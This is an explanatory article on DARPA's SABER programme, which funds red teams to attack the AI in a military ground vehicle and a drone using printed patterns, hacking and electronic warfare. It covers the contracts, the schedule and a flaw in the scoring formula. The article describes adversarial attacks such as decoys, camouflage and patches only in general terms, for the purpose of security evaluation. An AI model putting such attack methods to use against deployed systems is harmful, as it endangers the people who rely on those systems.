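The US defense research agency DARPA states on its *SABER* page that researchers have not practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". It describes earlier tests as taking place in simulation or in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield.

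DARPA wrote this after one of its earlier programmes, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), had worked on defences for several years. DARPA evidently didn't think GARD's laboratory work had resolved the risk to deployed systems.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper limit on how well attacks work. Real attackers rarely have the model's parameters, and a patch in the field has to work despite glare, weather and changing angles. This argument, like a similar one by Wu and colleagues about digital tests, holds only for attacks that researchers have tested at full strength. Defended models could still do worse in the field than in the laboratory, because many laboratory tests used weak attacks and because dust and blur lower accuracy even without an attack.

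### What SABER will test

SABER pays a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack systems that the US military could deploy within one to three years. The team may use printed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack works through the system's AI. The programme has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments lasting about a week.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
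|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, satellite positioning, laser scanner, radar | Cameras, thermal |
| The attackers try to reduce | Average speed on the way to a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Planned location | Seattle area | West Point, New York |

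Only the second exercise comes close to target recognition. The ground vehicle's models distinguish passable ground from obstacles, and making them brake for a shadow is a different problem from hiding a tank. Bastian (2025), the programme manager, illustrated SABER with an infrared target-recognition system facing a decoy and camouflage, but the slide labels the example notional.

The red team starts without passwords or model parameters. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it will also try different levels of knowledge, from full access to almost none. This could show how much less effective an attack on a real vehicle is when the attacker has to guess at the model. Laboratory studies have measured this loss almost entirely on digital images.

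At least three companies won contracts in 2026. BidPulsar, a site that republishes federal contract notices, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February. BAE Systems received $3.9 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Kitware is leading the work on physical attacks.

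If the programme began in February 2026, the first exercise started in June and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. The schedule may have slipped, since Kitware announced its contract only in May.

### What its results could show

SABER's main score could be hard to interpret even if DARPA publishes it. The score measures the red team:

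$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights $\theta$ add to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% over each exercise.

The score can rise that much without the attacks doing any more damage. With equal weights and all three values at 0.9 in a first experiment, the score is 1.11. If the team later halves its work and lowers $T$ and $C$ to 0.5, the score rises 42% to 1.58, although the vehicle still drives at 90% of its normal speed. To judge how vulnerable the vehicle is, readers need $P$ by itself.

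SABER's findings may not become public, because it is a Secret-level programme and its contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. The findings could still influence official testing, since the military's operational test office is among the intended users of the methods.

DARPA also told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will pass its findings to the engineers who built the vehicles, but making those vehicles more robust is outside the programme. To learn anything about adversarial training, DARPA would have to run the same attacks on two versions of one system, one adversarially trained and one not. The published plans include no such comparison.
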